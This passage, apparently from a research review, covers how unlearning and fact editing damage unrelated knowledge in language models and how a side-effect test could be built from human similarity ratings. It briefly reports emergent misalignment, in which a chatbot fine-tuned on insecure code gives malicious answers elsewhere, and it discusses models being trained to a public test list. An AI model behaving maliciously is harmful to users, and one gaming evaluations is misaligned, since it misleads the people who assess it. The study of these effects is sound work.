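Suppose a model has only two parameters, f's gradient is (2, 1), and the step size is 0.01. If q's gradient is (1, 2), the product g_q · g_f is 4, and unlearning f raises the error on q by 0.04. If q's gradient is (1, −2), the product is zero and the error on q doesn't change. If q's gradient is (−2, −1), the product is −5 and the error on q falls by 0.05.

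In the linear model that Dolgova and Stich analyzed, an item's gradient is its vector multiplied by twice its error, so items with similar vectors have gradients that lie along nearly the same line. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on every layer and on the correct answer, so two items can have similar vectors in one layer but quite different gradients.

The formula is accurate only for small steps. Most interventions take many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so gradients calculated beforehand may not predict the final damage.

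### Private details in emails

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient similarity on knowledge that has little meaning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on news articles and emails from the energy company Enron, then had it unlearn some of the emails' private details, such as addresses. The model also forgot private details the researchers hadn't selected. Before unlearning, it gave 14.5% of the details correctly when asked. After gradient ascent on a fifth of them, it gave 0.5% of the selected details and 0.4% of the others correctly.

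To find out what determined the spread, the researchers calculated a forgetting score for each unselected detail:

log P(detail before unlearning) − log P(detail after unlearning).

They then correlated this score with three measures of how closely the detail was connected to the selected ones.

| Measure of closeness | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Product of the detail's gradient and the average gradient of the selected details | 0.73 |
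| Cosine similarity of internal vectors, in the best layer | 0.36 |
| Closeness in a network of who emailed whom | −0.04 |

Gradients explained about 53% of the variance in forgetting after gradient ascent, while vectors explained 13%. With NPO, the correlation between gradients and forgetting was lower, at 0.55. Vectors from the first layer did not predict forgetting, and a correlation appeared only from about layer 16. Every question followed the template "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]", so differences in question form are unlikely to explain the result.

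The comparison between gradients and vectors is slightly uneven. Chen and colleagues used the full product of the gradients, which is larger for items with larger gradients, even when the gradients point in much the same direction. The cosine between vectors ignores their length. Some of the 0.73 may therefore reflect how sensitive each detail was to any change in the model, rather than its connection to the selected details.

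The result for email contacts is also weak evidence about human similarity judgments. Nobody rated how similar the contacts were, and people who email each other may not be alike. The private details would be hard to rate too, since two phone numbers are not similar in any useful sense. For private details, a designer can't rely on social connections to find what else a model will forget, but meaning may still be useful for birds or historians.

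Finally, it was desirable in this study for forgetting to spread to the unselected details, because they were private too. The correlations don't show whether gradients also predict damage to knowledge the model should keep.

### Facts that should change and facts that should stay

An earlier study of fact editing had looked at both kinds of knowledge. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts:

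GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

Here q_x and a_x are the question and original answer for the edited fact, q_y and a_y are those for a related fact, and ∇P is the gradient of the probability that the model gives each answer. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the researchers expect the model to infer that he mainly speaks Arabic. They reasoned that this is more likely if the model stores his citizenship and language in the same parameters, because updating one would then change the other.

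Qin and colleagues tested this with ROME and MEMIT on questions from RippleEdits, using GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. On must-change items, the correlation between GradSim and success was as high as 0.85, depending on the model, method and measure of success. The results formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one.

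On must-stay items, GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in the correct answer's probability. The paper takes this as confirmation that GradSim is relevant only where knowledge should change. But a network has no separate mechanism for changes that developers want. If similar gradients carry an edit from one fact to another, they should carry it to must-stay facts too. An edit may have raised the probability of some correct answers and lowered that of others. The average change could then be unrelated to GradSim even if the facts with similar gradients changed the most.

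Two of the paper's examples show that similarity in gradients can differ sharply from similarity in meaning. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Adding "not" reverses the statement's meaning, but its gradient was very similar to that of the statement without it. In a bilingual model, the same fact in English and Chinese had gradient similarities close to zero, and an edit in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other, even though people would call the two sentences equivalent. Similarity in meaning would be a poor guide to the effects of an edit in both cases.

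### Crowded neighborhoods

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) give a clearer predictor of damage to facts that should stay the same. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and collected related facts that each edit should leave unchanged. They calculated the negative ripple rate, the share of these facts that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. This rate averaged 64.7% and ranged from 54.5% to 71.2% across the methods.

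They then measured how tightly the must-stay facts clustered inside the unedited model. Each fact has a key, the internal vector that the edited layer uses to look it up. The density of the facts around an edit is

λ = 1 / (average squared distance of the keys from their mean).

λ is 2 when the average squared distance is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.1. The researchers divided the edits into thirds by density. Edits with denser groups of must-stay facts damaged more of those facts, which was the clearest pattern the researchers found for damage. Denser groups did not bring a comparable increase in the must-change facts that updated correctly.

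Damage also rose when the keys of the must-stay facts were closer to the key of the edited fact. The results for gradient similarity were much like those of Qin and colleagues. With most methods, edits spread more successfully to must-change facts with similar gradients, but the link between gradient similarity and damage to must-stay facts was weaker. The two studies used similar gradient measures and questions from the same benchmark, so their evidence isn't fully independent.

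Huang and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causes. A dense group may differ from a sparse one in other ways, such as containing more facts about the edited subject, which were especially vulnerable in earlier tests. The study of these patterns also covered only GPT-J, a model from 2021.

Density is a property of a whole neighborhood, so rating each fact's similarity to the target would not reveal it. A designer could calculate density from a map of human similarity judgments, but nobody appears to have tested whether density measured this way predicts damage to a model.

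### Items that are easy to forget

All of these measures relate an item to the target. But some items may be fragile whatever the target is, as the oboes seemed to be. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested this by fine-tuning 85 copies of the language model OLMo, each on a different task. They checked how well each copy still predicted about 140,000 documents from the model's original training data.

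The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. Each entry z_ij is the forgetting of document j after the model learned task i, measured by the increase in prediction error. The simplest way to approximate the table is

z_ij ≈ α_i·β_j,

where α_i is the strength of the task and β_j is the fragility of the document. Suppose two tasks have strengths of 1 and 2, and two documents have fragilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The predicted forgetting is 0.1 and 0.3 after the first task, and 0.2 and 0.6 after the second. The second document always suffers three times as much, whatever the model learns. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one, and adding more products of this kind gives a higher rank.

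The rank-one approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting in the OLMo models, and adding two more products raised that to at least 69%. Three products explained over 88% of the variation for two other model families, Pythia and MPT, but only about 65% for the newer OLMo 2. Jin and Ren conclude that forgetting follows more complicated patterns in more recent and capable models. A list of fragile items may therefore be less useful for current models than for the models tested.

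The additional products capture effects that depend on the task. For example, OLMo forgot documents from Stack Overflow, a programming website, less when it learned to summarize and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. This seems hard to predict from the topics.

Similarity between the tasks and documents hardly predicted forgetting. In the smallest OLMo model, the correlation was −0.05 for shared words, 0.02 for the similarity of text representations and 0.06 for gradient similarity. The gradient result is far below the 0.73 that Chen and colleagues found, but their items were short private details of the same kind, while Jin and Ren compared whole training tasks with long documents on many subjects. Fine-tuning on a whole task may also move the parameters too far for gradients at the start to predict forgetting well.

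Jin and Ren found that past damage was a better guide than closeness in meaning. After fine-tuning a model on a new task, they measured forgetting on only 30 random examples and predicted the rest from the patterns in earlier tasks. In one test with a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, the best program reached an F-score of 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for guessing. A program that learned from past cases to predict forgetting from a text's content reached 55.5. Content can therefore help predict forgetting even if plain similarity doesn't, perhaps because the program learns which kinds of text are easily forgotten.

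A developer who repeatedly modifies the same model could use this approach to find items that often break. Testing these items would complement testing the target's neighbors, but it would give a poor estimate of average damage because the developer chose them for being unusually vulnerable.

### Surprising information spreads further

The damage from an intervention can depend as much on the information it adds as on the knowledge already in the model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when a model learns a single odd text. One text described strange facts about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

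The researchers call this priming. They generated 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "ramen", and trained a separate copy of a model on each text. They then gave each copy unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score is the average over these prompts of

P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training).

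If training raised the probability of "vermilion" from 0.01% to 1% for every prompt, the score would be 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword, in its place in the text, before training. Priming was stronger for less likely keywords, with a clear effect below a probability of about one in a thousand and little above it. The pattern appeared in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among the 110 texts that shared each keyword, which all used the same test prompts, so it doesn't merely reflect some words being rarer than others.

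The relationship appeared in PaLM 2 after the model had been trained on a text only three times, even when those exposures were 20 training steps apart.

Sun and colleagues also raised the keyword's probability directly, by adding intermediate descriptions to 48 of the texts that caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but other ways of rewriting the texts reduced priming less. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. In PaLM 2, priming increased as the model memorized the text, but this link did not appear in Gemma or Llama.

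The keyword's probability predicts how strongly it intrudes, but not which prompts it intrudes on. Closeness in meaning still helped predict the prompts, since a color mostly intruded on prompts about colors and much less on prompts about countries or jobs. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in New York, a designer could first check the probability the model gives "New York" as the answer. The lower it is, the more reason to test whether the model starts placing other things there too.

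### Effects far from the training topic

Some priming occurred outside the theme, and narrow fine-tuning can affect distant behavior much more strongly. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, a chatbot fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Neighbors chosen by topic would be other programming questions, so testing them could miss this change entirely.

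People might still see a connection between the behaviors if they compared them by apparent intent instead of topic. Writing unsafe code without saying so and giving someone harmful advice both betray a user's trust. Asking people to compare intent could therefore help a designer choose more useful side-effect tests. This is only a possibility, and the connection is much easier to see after someone has discovered the effect.

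### Access to the model and damage that matters

Some of these predictors, but not all, require access to the model. Human similarity ratings have an advantage over those that do, because they work for any model.

| Predictor | What a designer needs | Evidence on items outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Question form | The forgotten questions | Larger losses for famous people, but not for fictitious authors |
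| Gradient similarity | The model's weights | Strong for private details, weak or absent for must-stay facts |
| Density | The model's internal vectors | More damage in dense groups of must-stay facts, in one model |
| Fragility | Results of earlier changes to the same model | Over half of the variation in forgetting in OLMo |
| Surprise | The probabilities of the model's next words | More intrusion by unlikely keywords in three model families |

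Evaluators can compare the form of two questions, or record which items broke last time, without the model's weights. They need the weights to get gradients and internal vectors, which is a problem mainly for outside evaluators, because developers have the weights of their own models. Gradients are also hard to use at scale, since each one has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

Choosing test items by gradient similarity or past fragility gives each model a different test, even when testers have the access they need to do it. This makes results as hard to compare across models as when items are chosen using each model's own vectors.

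These predictors also don't show which damage matters to people. A gradient doesn't reflect that a mistake about the safe dose of a drug could do far more harm than a mistake about a forum post. Similarity ratings don't measure importance either. People may judge two obscure moths to be almost identical, but few users would notice if a model confused them. Designers need to judge separately how much each vulnerable item matters, whichever way they find it.

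None of these studies compared its predictors with human similarity ratings. They compared them with professions, web links, email contacts, shared words and the models' own vectors, and human ratings might have done better or worse than any of these. The results still show that a designer who looks only for things similar to the target can miss negated statements, fragile knowledge and questions with a familiar form.

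## How could a test set be built from human judgments, and how would one know it is better?

Nobody appears to have published a side-effect test set whose items were chosen using human similarity ratings. RippleBench comes closest, but Rinberg and colleagues only asked people to check neighbors that an embedding model had already picked. For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues had people remove concepts that image generators drew badly. Bushipaka and colleagues review the other selection rules used in unlearning studies, which are based on links, shared domains or question form.

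*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) offers a precedent from research on damage to people's knowledge. It used human ratings to choose items for testing patients with semantic dementia. Atypical things also tend to be unfamiliar, so an ordinary list can't show which of the two makes them vulnerable. To separate them, the researchers assembled 16 groups of three items that raters found equally familiar but not equally typical. On a 7-point typicality scale, each group had one item rated 1 to 2 (highly typical), one rated 2 to 4.5 and one rated above 4.5. The patients did worse on both atypical and unfamiliar items, and each effect held regardless of the other property. A designer could use the same kind of matching to test a modified model.

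### Choosing and rating the candidates

Suppose a developer wants a language model to unlearn the American robin but keep its knowledge of all other animals. Raters first need to know which bird is meant. In Britain, "robin" means a different, smaller bird, so they should see the full name and a photograph. They also need to know what kind of similarity to judge. Here they could compare the animals' food, habitat and behavior, because the test questions will be about those. For an image generator, they would compare appearance instead.

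The designer then collects 39 other animals from several sources. These could include animals that people name when asked what is like a robin, the robin's siblings in WordNet, its neighbors in an outside embedding model and in the tested model's own vectors, and random animals. If all the candidates came from one embedding model, the ratings could only reorder that model's list, and similar animals missing from the list would never be found.

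Forty animals form 780 pairs and 9,880 triplets, but a test for one target, such as the robin, needs only the 39 pairs that include it. Asking how similar each other animal is to a robin, and how similar a robin is to each other animal, makes 78 comparisons. Different people should rate the two directions, because rating both in a row can create an asymmetry that isn't otherwise there. If the average ratings for the two directions don't reliably differ, the designer can combine them.

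Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, collected judgments about robins in another way. People saw two animals and chose the one more similar to a robin. Comparing every pair took 36 comparisons for nine other animals, but would take 741 for 39. Ratings are therefore more practical for a longer list.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ratings of words become reliable with 10 to 15 raters, but comparisons between close neighbors may need more. People can easily agree that a bluebird is more like a robin than a salmon is, but they agree less easily on which of two thrushes is closer. If two people's ratings of the close neighbors correlated at only 0.2, the average ratings from two groups of 15 would correlate at 0.79, and those from two groups of 40 at 0.91.

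With 40 raters for each direction, the 78 comparisons need 3,120 ratings. Conde and colleagues estimate that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour, so this would take about three hours of work. At the slowest pace in the study of rock photographs, it would take about eight. At the $10 an hour that Marti and colleagues paid, the ratings would cost roughly $30 to $80, plus fees and time for instructions.

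### Near, middle and far

The designer can then sort the animals into three groups using cutoffs chosen in advance. More groups would suggest a precision that the ratings may not have. If individual ratings on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 40 people has a standard error of about 0.3, so an animal rated 5.8 could belong on either side of a cutoff at 6. The table shows what the groups might look like, though the placements are guesses.

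| Group | Average rating | Typical birds | Atypical birds | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 6 to 10 | Bluebird, blackbird | Few or none | None |
| Middle | 3 to 6 | Dove | Chicken, vulture | Bat |
| Far | Below 3 | Few or none | Penguin, ostrich | Salmon, earthworm |

Shepard's law implies placing the most test items near the target, while the formula for gradient ascent implies placing more at middle distances. Until someone measures the damage curve for the method in question, 13 animals in each group is a reasonable compromise.

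Typicality is hard to balance across these groups because the robin is itself a typical bird, so most of its close neighbors are typical too. If near birds showed more damage than far ones, the cause might be their typicality rather than their similarity to the robin. The designer can best separate the two in the middle group, by looking for typical and atypical birds that are equally similar to the robin and equally familiar. Rating the typicality of 25 birds with 15 raters would take only 375 more ratings.

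Similarity judgments can also miss associations between animals. Robins eat earthworms, so the two are closely associated, but they live quite differently. In a second set of 78 comparisons, people could judge how strongly one animal brings the other to mind. The designer could then move associated animals from the far group to a group of their own.

Finally, the test should include some items unrelated to the ratings, such as random concepts and items that earlier interventions damaged. These are the most likely to reveal problems like the one with oboes.

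### Labels and matched questions

Most, but not all, questions about other animals are must-stay items. After a model unlearns the American robin, it should no longer know that the robin is Michigan's state bird, so "What is Michigan's state bird?" is a must-change item even though it doesn't mention robins. If a question asks for any member of the thrush family, the model can correctly name another thrush. The designer should accept any such answer or leave the question out.

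Some questions combine knowledge the model should forget with knowledge it should keep, such as "What do robins and penguins eat?" when only robins are to be forgotten. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites an argument by Thaker and colleagues that testing the two separately can overstate progress, because real requests often mix them. A designer could include some mixed questions and score only the part of the answer about penguins. The other must-stay questions should appear both alone and after a sentence about robins.

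An image generator needs a different rule for the target itself. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that prompts for an erased flower, the Alpine sea holly, produced images resembling similar flowers. If robins are erased and a prompt for a robin produces a sparrow, the erasure may have worked. The picture is not evidence of damage to sparrows, which only prompts for sparrows can test.

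Near and far animals should differ as little as possible in anything except closeness. Three properties need matching:

- **Question form.** Every animal gets the same mix of questions. Half are worded like the forgotten ones and half are worded differently, using the cutoffs from Chang and Lee. Form then can't explain a difference between the groups, and comparing the two halves shows its own effect.
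- **Word frequency.** The far animals should be about as well known as the near ones. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes familiarity estimates from GPT-4o for more than 400,000 words and phrases. They correlated with human ratings at 0.66 to 0.87, which is good enough for a first selection.
- **Initial accuracy.** If the original model answers 95% of questions about salmon correctly but only 70% of those about bluebirds, its knowledge of bluebirds may be more fragile for reasons unrelated to robins.

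Matching questions on initial accuracy can make a model look damaged when it isn't. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and the designer keeps the question because the model got it right once. If all the questions were like this, accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to about 70% on the next run, even if the model hadn't been modified. The designer should use one run to select the questions and a separate run to measure the original accuracy.

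### How many questions?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests like this. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 questions and 1.3 points with 500. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so 50 questions would give 90% plus or minus 8 points.

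This assumes that the questions are independent, but a model that has lost its knowledge of bluebirds will probably get several questions about them wrong. The table shows the best-case and worst-case standard errors at 90% accuracy with ten questions per concept.

| Questions | Concepts | Independent questions | All questions on a concept fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
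| 500 | 50 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

In the worst case, 500 questions on 50 concepts give the designer no more information than 50 questions would. Real tests fall between that case and one where all 500 questions are independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test, 3.05 times as large on another, and 1.88 times as large on a set of math problems translated into several languages.

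A designer should therefore add concepts before adding questions about each one. With 13 near animals and 13 questions about each, the near group has 169 questions, but its standard error could be as high as 8.3 points, which is too large to detect a moderate drop. A test with 120 animals, including the robin, would need 238 comparisons instead of 78, and with 40 near animals the highest standard error would fall to 4.7 points.

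Comparing the two models' answers question by question makes the test more sensitive. Suppose accuracy on 500 independent questions falls from 90% to 85%, because 7% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. If the designer treats the two scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. Using the change on each question reduces it to 1.3 points. If 9% of answers still changed, detecting a 5-point drop 80% of the time would take about 270 independent questions, and detecting a 2-point drop would take about 1,760.

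Miller also recommends asking each question several times or, for short answers, using the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Both reduce the noise in the measurements. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting instead, since that changes the behavior being tested.

Showing that an intervention did no harm is harder than detecting damage. A designer might decide in advance that a change of less than 2 points is acceptable, then require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within that limit. With a standard error of 1.3, the interval extends 2.2 points in each direction, so even a test that found no change would fail. About 1,000 independent questions would make it possible to pass.

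*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind and two other checks. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The other uses a change with a known effect, which the test should detect. For the robin test, that change could be training a model to give wrong answers about sparrows. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

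Testing three groups after each of five unlearning methods makes 15 comparisons. If none of the methods did any damage and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this, for example with Holm's method. Under that method, the strongest result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/15, the next only if its p-value is below 0.05/14, and so on.

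### Testing whether human ratings help

A carefully built test could still be no better than a list of embedding neighbors. To find out, researchers would have to measure damage to many concepts, including ones that none of the selection rules would have picked, and check which rule best predicted the damage.

Researchers might choose 20 targets and 200 other concepts. Applying five intervention methods to four models for each target would produce 400 modified models. Asking each modified model ten questions about each of the 200 concepts would produce 800,000 answers. People would also rate the similarity of all 4,000 target-concept pairs. With 15 raters per pair, this is 60,000 ratings, which would cost about $600 to $1,500 at the earlier rates.

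The researchers could then predict the damage D to each concept with a formula such as

D = s + aA + wW + b₁H + b₂O + b₃E + b₄G + b₅F.

Here, s is the overall strength of the intervention, and A and W are the concept's initial accuracy and word frequency. The other terms measure its closeness to the target by human similarity ratings (H), distance in an ontology (O), embedding distance (E), gradient similarity (G) and question form (F). The researchers would estimate the weights from some of the data, predict damage in the rest, and repeat the process without H. If the predictions were worse without H, human ratings would provide information that the other measures lack.

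The researchers should hold out whole targets and whole concepts, and in separate tests whole methods and models. If they held out random combinations of target and concept instead, the formula could do well just by learning which concepts, such as oboes, are fragile. Jin and Ren similarly predicted forgetting after held-out tasks, some from different collections than the tasks used for fitting. The strength s is unknown for a new target, but it is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect which concepts the formula ranks as most at risk.

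Researchers could also test how well each measure works alone when only a few concepts can be tested. They could use each measure to select 20 of the 200 concepts, then count how many of those are among the 20 most damaged. A random selection would include two on average. No measure could be expected to identify all 20, because ten questions per concept are too few to measure damage precisely. To see how high a score is realistic, the researchers could split each concept's questions into two halves and compare the lists of most damaged concepts that result.

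### Adding information or only reducing noise?

Even if human ratings improved the predictions, they might not capture anything that embeddings miss. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The link between them should disappear once a researcher controls for temperature. But if the researcher controls for people's rough impressions of the heat instead, some of the effect of temperature remains, and ice cream sales seem to predict deaths independently of temperature. This happened in 92% of simulations with 120 days of data.

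If embedding distance and human ratings were both noisy measures of the same closeness, adding the ratings would improve the predictions by averaging out some of the noise. This improvement could be mistaken for evidence that the ratings capture something embedding distance misses, and more data makes that mistake more likely. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, the false-positive rate was 16% when the measures had a reliability of 0.8, and 48% when it was 0.4. The validation experiment would be of similar size, with 4,000 pairs.

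Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate how noisy each measure is and correct for it. A simpler check would be to replace the human ratings with a second and third embedding model. If these models improved the predictions just as much, designers would have little reason to pay raters. If only the human ratings helped, they would be worth paying for regardless of why they helped.

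Concepts on which the measures disagree would be especially informative. A blackbird is probably close to a robin by every measure, so it can't help decide between the measures.

The NetFive data from Bui and colleagues would allow a cheap pilot study, since they already show how much erasing each of 25 concepts damages every other one. Having 15 people rate all 300 pairs in both directions would take 9,000 ratings. The pilot would mainly show whether the procedure works. It would be unlikely to show a difference between human ratings and the alternatives, because any sensible measure would rate concepts such as a spaniel and a church as dissimilar.

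### Cost and coverage

Human ratings are practical for checking an important intervention, but not for a benchmark with thousands of targets, because the cost grows with the number of targets. Repeating the 78 comparisons with 15 raters for all 584 seed topics in RippleBench would take about 683,000 ratings and cost $7,000 to $17,000. Doing the same for the 21,919 edits in CounterFact would take more than 25 million ratings.

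Ordinary raters don't know specialist topics, so Rinberg and colleagues gave their raters only the easier biology questions. Experts could rate the specialist topics, but they are scarcer and more expensive, and they may group things differently from the people who use the model.

Behaviors have no ready-made ratings either. If developers wanted a chatbot to flatter users less, a designer could write short descriptions of other behaviors, such as giving encouragement, agreeing with a false statement or declining to criticize a poem. People could rate how similar each one is to flattery in apparent intent. This would be easy, but nobody appears to have tested whether such ratings predict side effects.

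### Whose ratings?

Cultural differences can change the neighborhood of even a common animal. A British rater who pictures a European robin instead of an American one will choose different neighbors. Rogers and colleagues similarly note that cheddar, which counts as a more familiar cheese than brie in their own items, may be more familiar only in Britain.

People within one country differ too. Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. People who saw the same comparison twice gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers grouped people with similar patterns of answers and found 5 to 13 groups for each animal. They also report an average agreement between people of 50%. This figure is hard to interpret because random answers to a question with two options would also match half the time, yet agreement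 for some concepts was as low as 33%.

The participants were largely unaware of these differences. Across most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of people to give the same answer as they did. Developers who choose neighbors by hand are likely to make the same mistake, so their confidence in a list is poor evidence that others would agree with it.

A designer can recruit raters from each country where many people use the model and average their ratings separately for each country. Any animal that one group considers close to the target should be in the test, even if its overall average is in the middle. This makes the list longer, but it keeps a large group of raters from outvoting a smaller one.

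### Ratings from a model

Language models could supply ratings at almost no cost. Heyman and Heyman (2023) found in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* that ChatGPT's typicality ratings were about as consistent as those of people who repeated the task a day later. The ratings also resemble people's, so paid raters in online studies could submit a chatbot's answers as their own.

Conde and colleagues advise checking a model's ratings against human ones before publishing them. They recommend collecting new human ratings for at least several hundred words, because existing ratings may be in the model's training data. They consider model ratings of little use if their correlation with human ratings is below 0.7. They also cite Trott, who found that GPT-4 overrated the similarity of opposites and did particularly badly on pairs of concrete words. Pairs such as a robin and a sparrow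 are concrete, so good results on other kinds of words wouldn't be enough to justify using a model here.

If the model under test supplied the ratings, its errors could also affect which items the test included. It would be safer for a different model to narrow hundreds of candidates to about 40 and for people to rate those. The validation experiment could include model-generated ratings as another predictor of damage. If they predicted it as well as human ratings did, their errors wouldn't matter much for this purpose.

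### Training for the test

Once a list of neighbors is public, developers can protect those neighbors and leave others unprotected, even without meaning to cheat. For example, if they followed Chang and Lee in training on questions worded like the forgotten ones, a test made only of such questions would understate the side effects.

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) describes FADE, a method that protects the five concepts closest to the target during training. As a check, the researchers tested the 100 closest, 95 of which had no direct protection. Accuracy stayed above 75% for both sets, so the protection wasn't limited to those five concepts. Among the ten closest concepts, accuracy was lowest for the nearest and rose with distance.

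A designer could build this check into the robin test by publishing half of the animals in each group and keeping the rest hidden. If a modified model did much better on the public animals than on the hidden ones, its public score would overstate how well it had kept its other knowledge. The two halves would need similar ratings, typicality and initial accuracy. The score on each half would also have a larger standard error than the score on the full set.

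Hiding which animals are in the test has limits, because anyone can guess that a test about robins will include blackbirds. The designer can still hide the questions and replace them regularly. If developers protected every animal that people consider close to a robin, they would prevent much of the damage that the near group was meant to find, so the random and previously damaged items would matter more.
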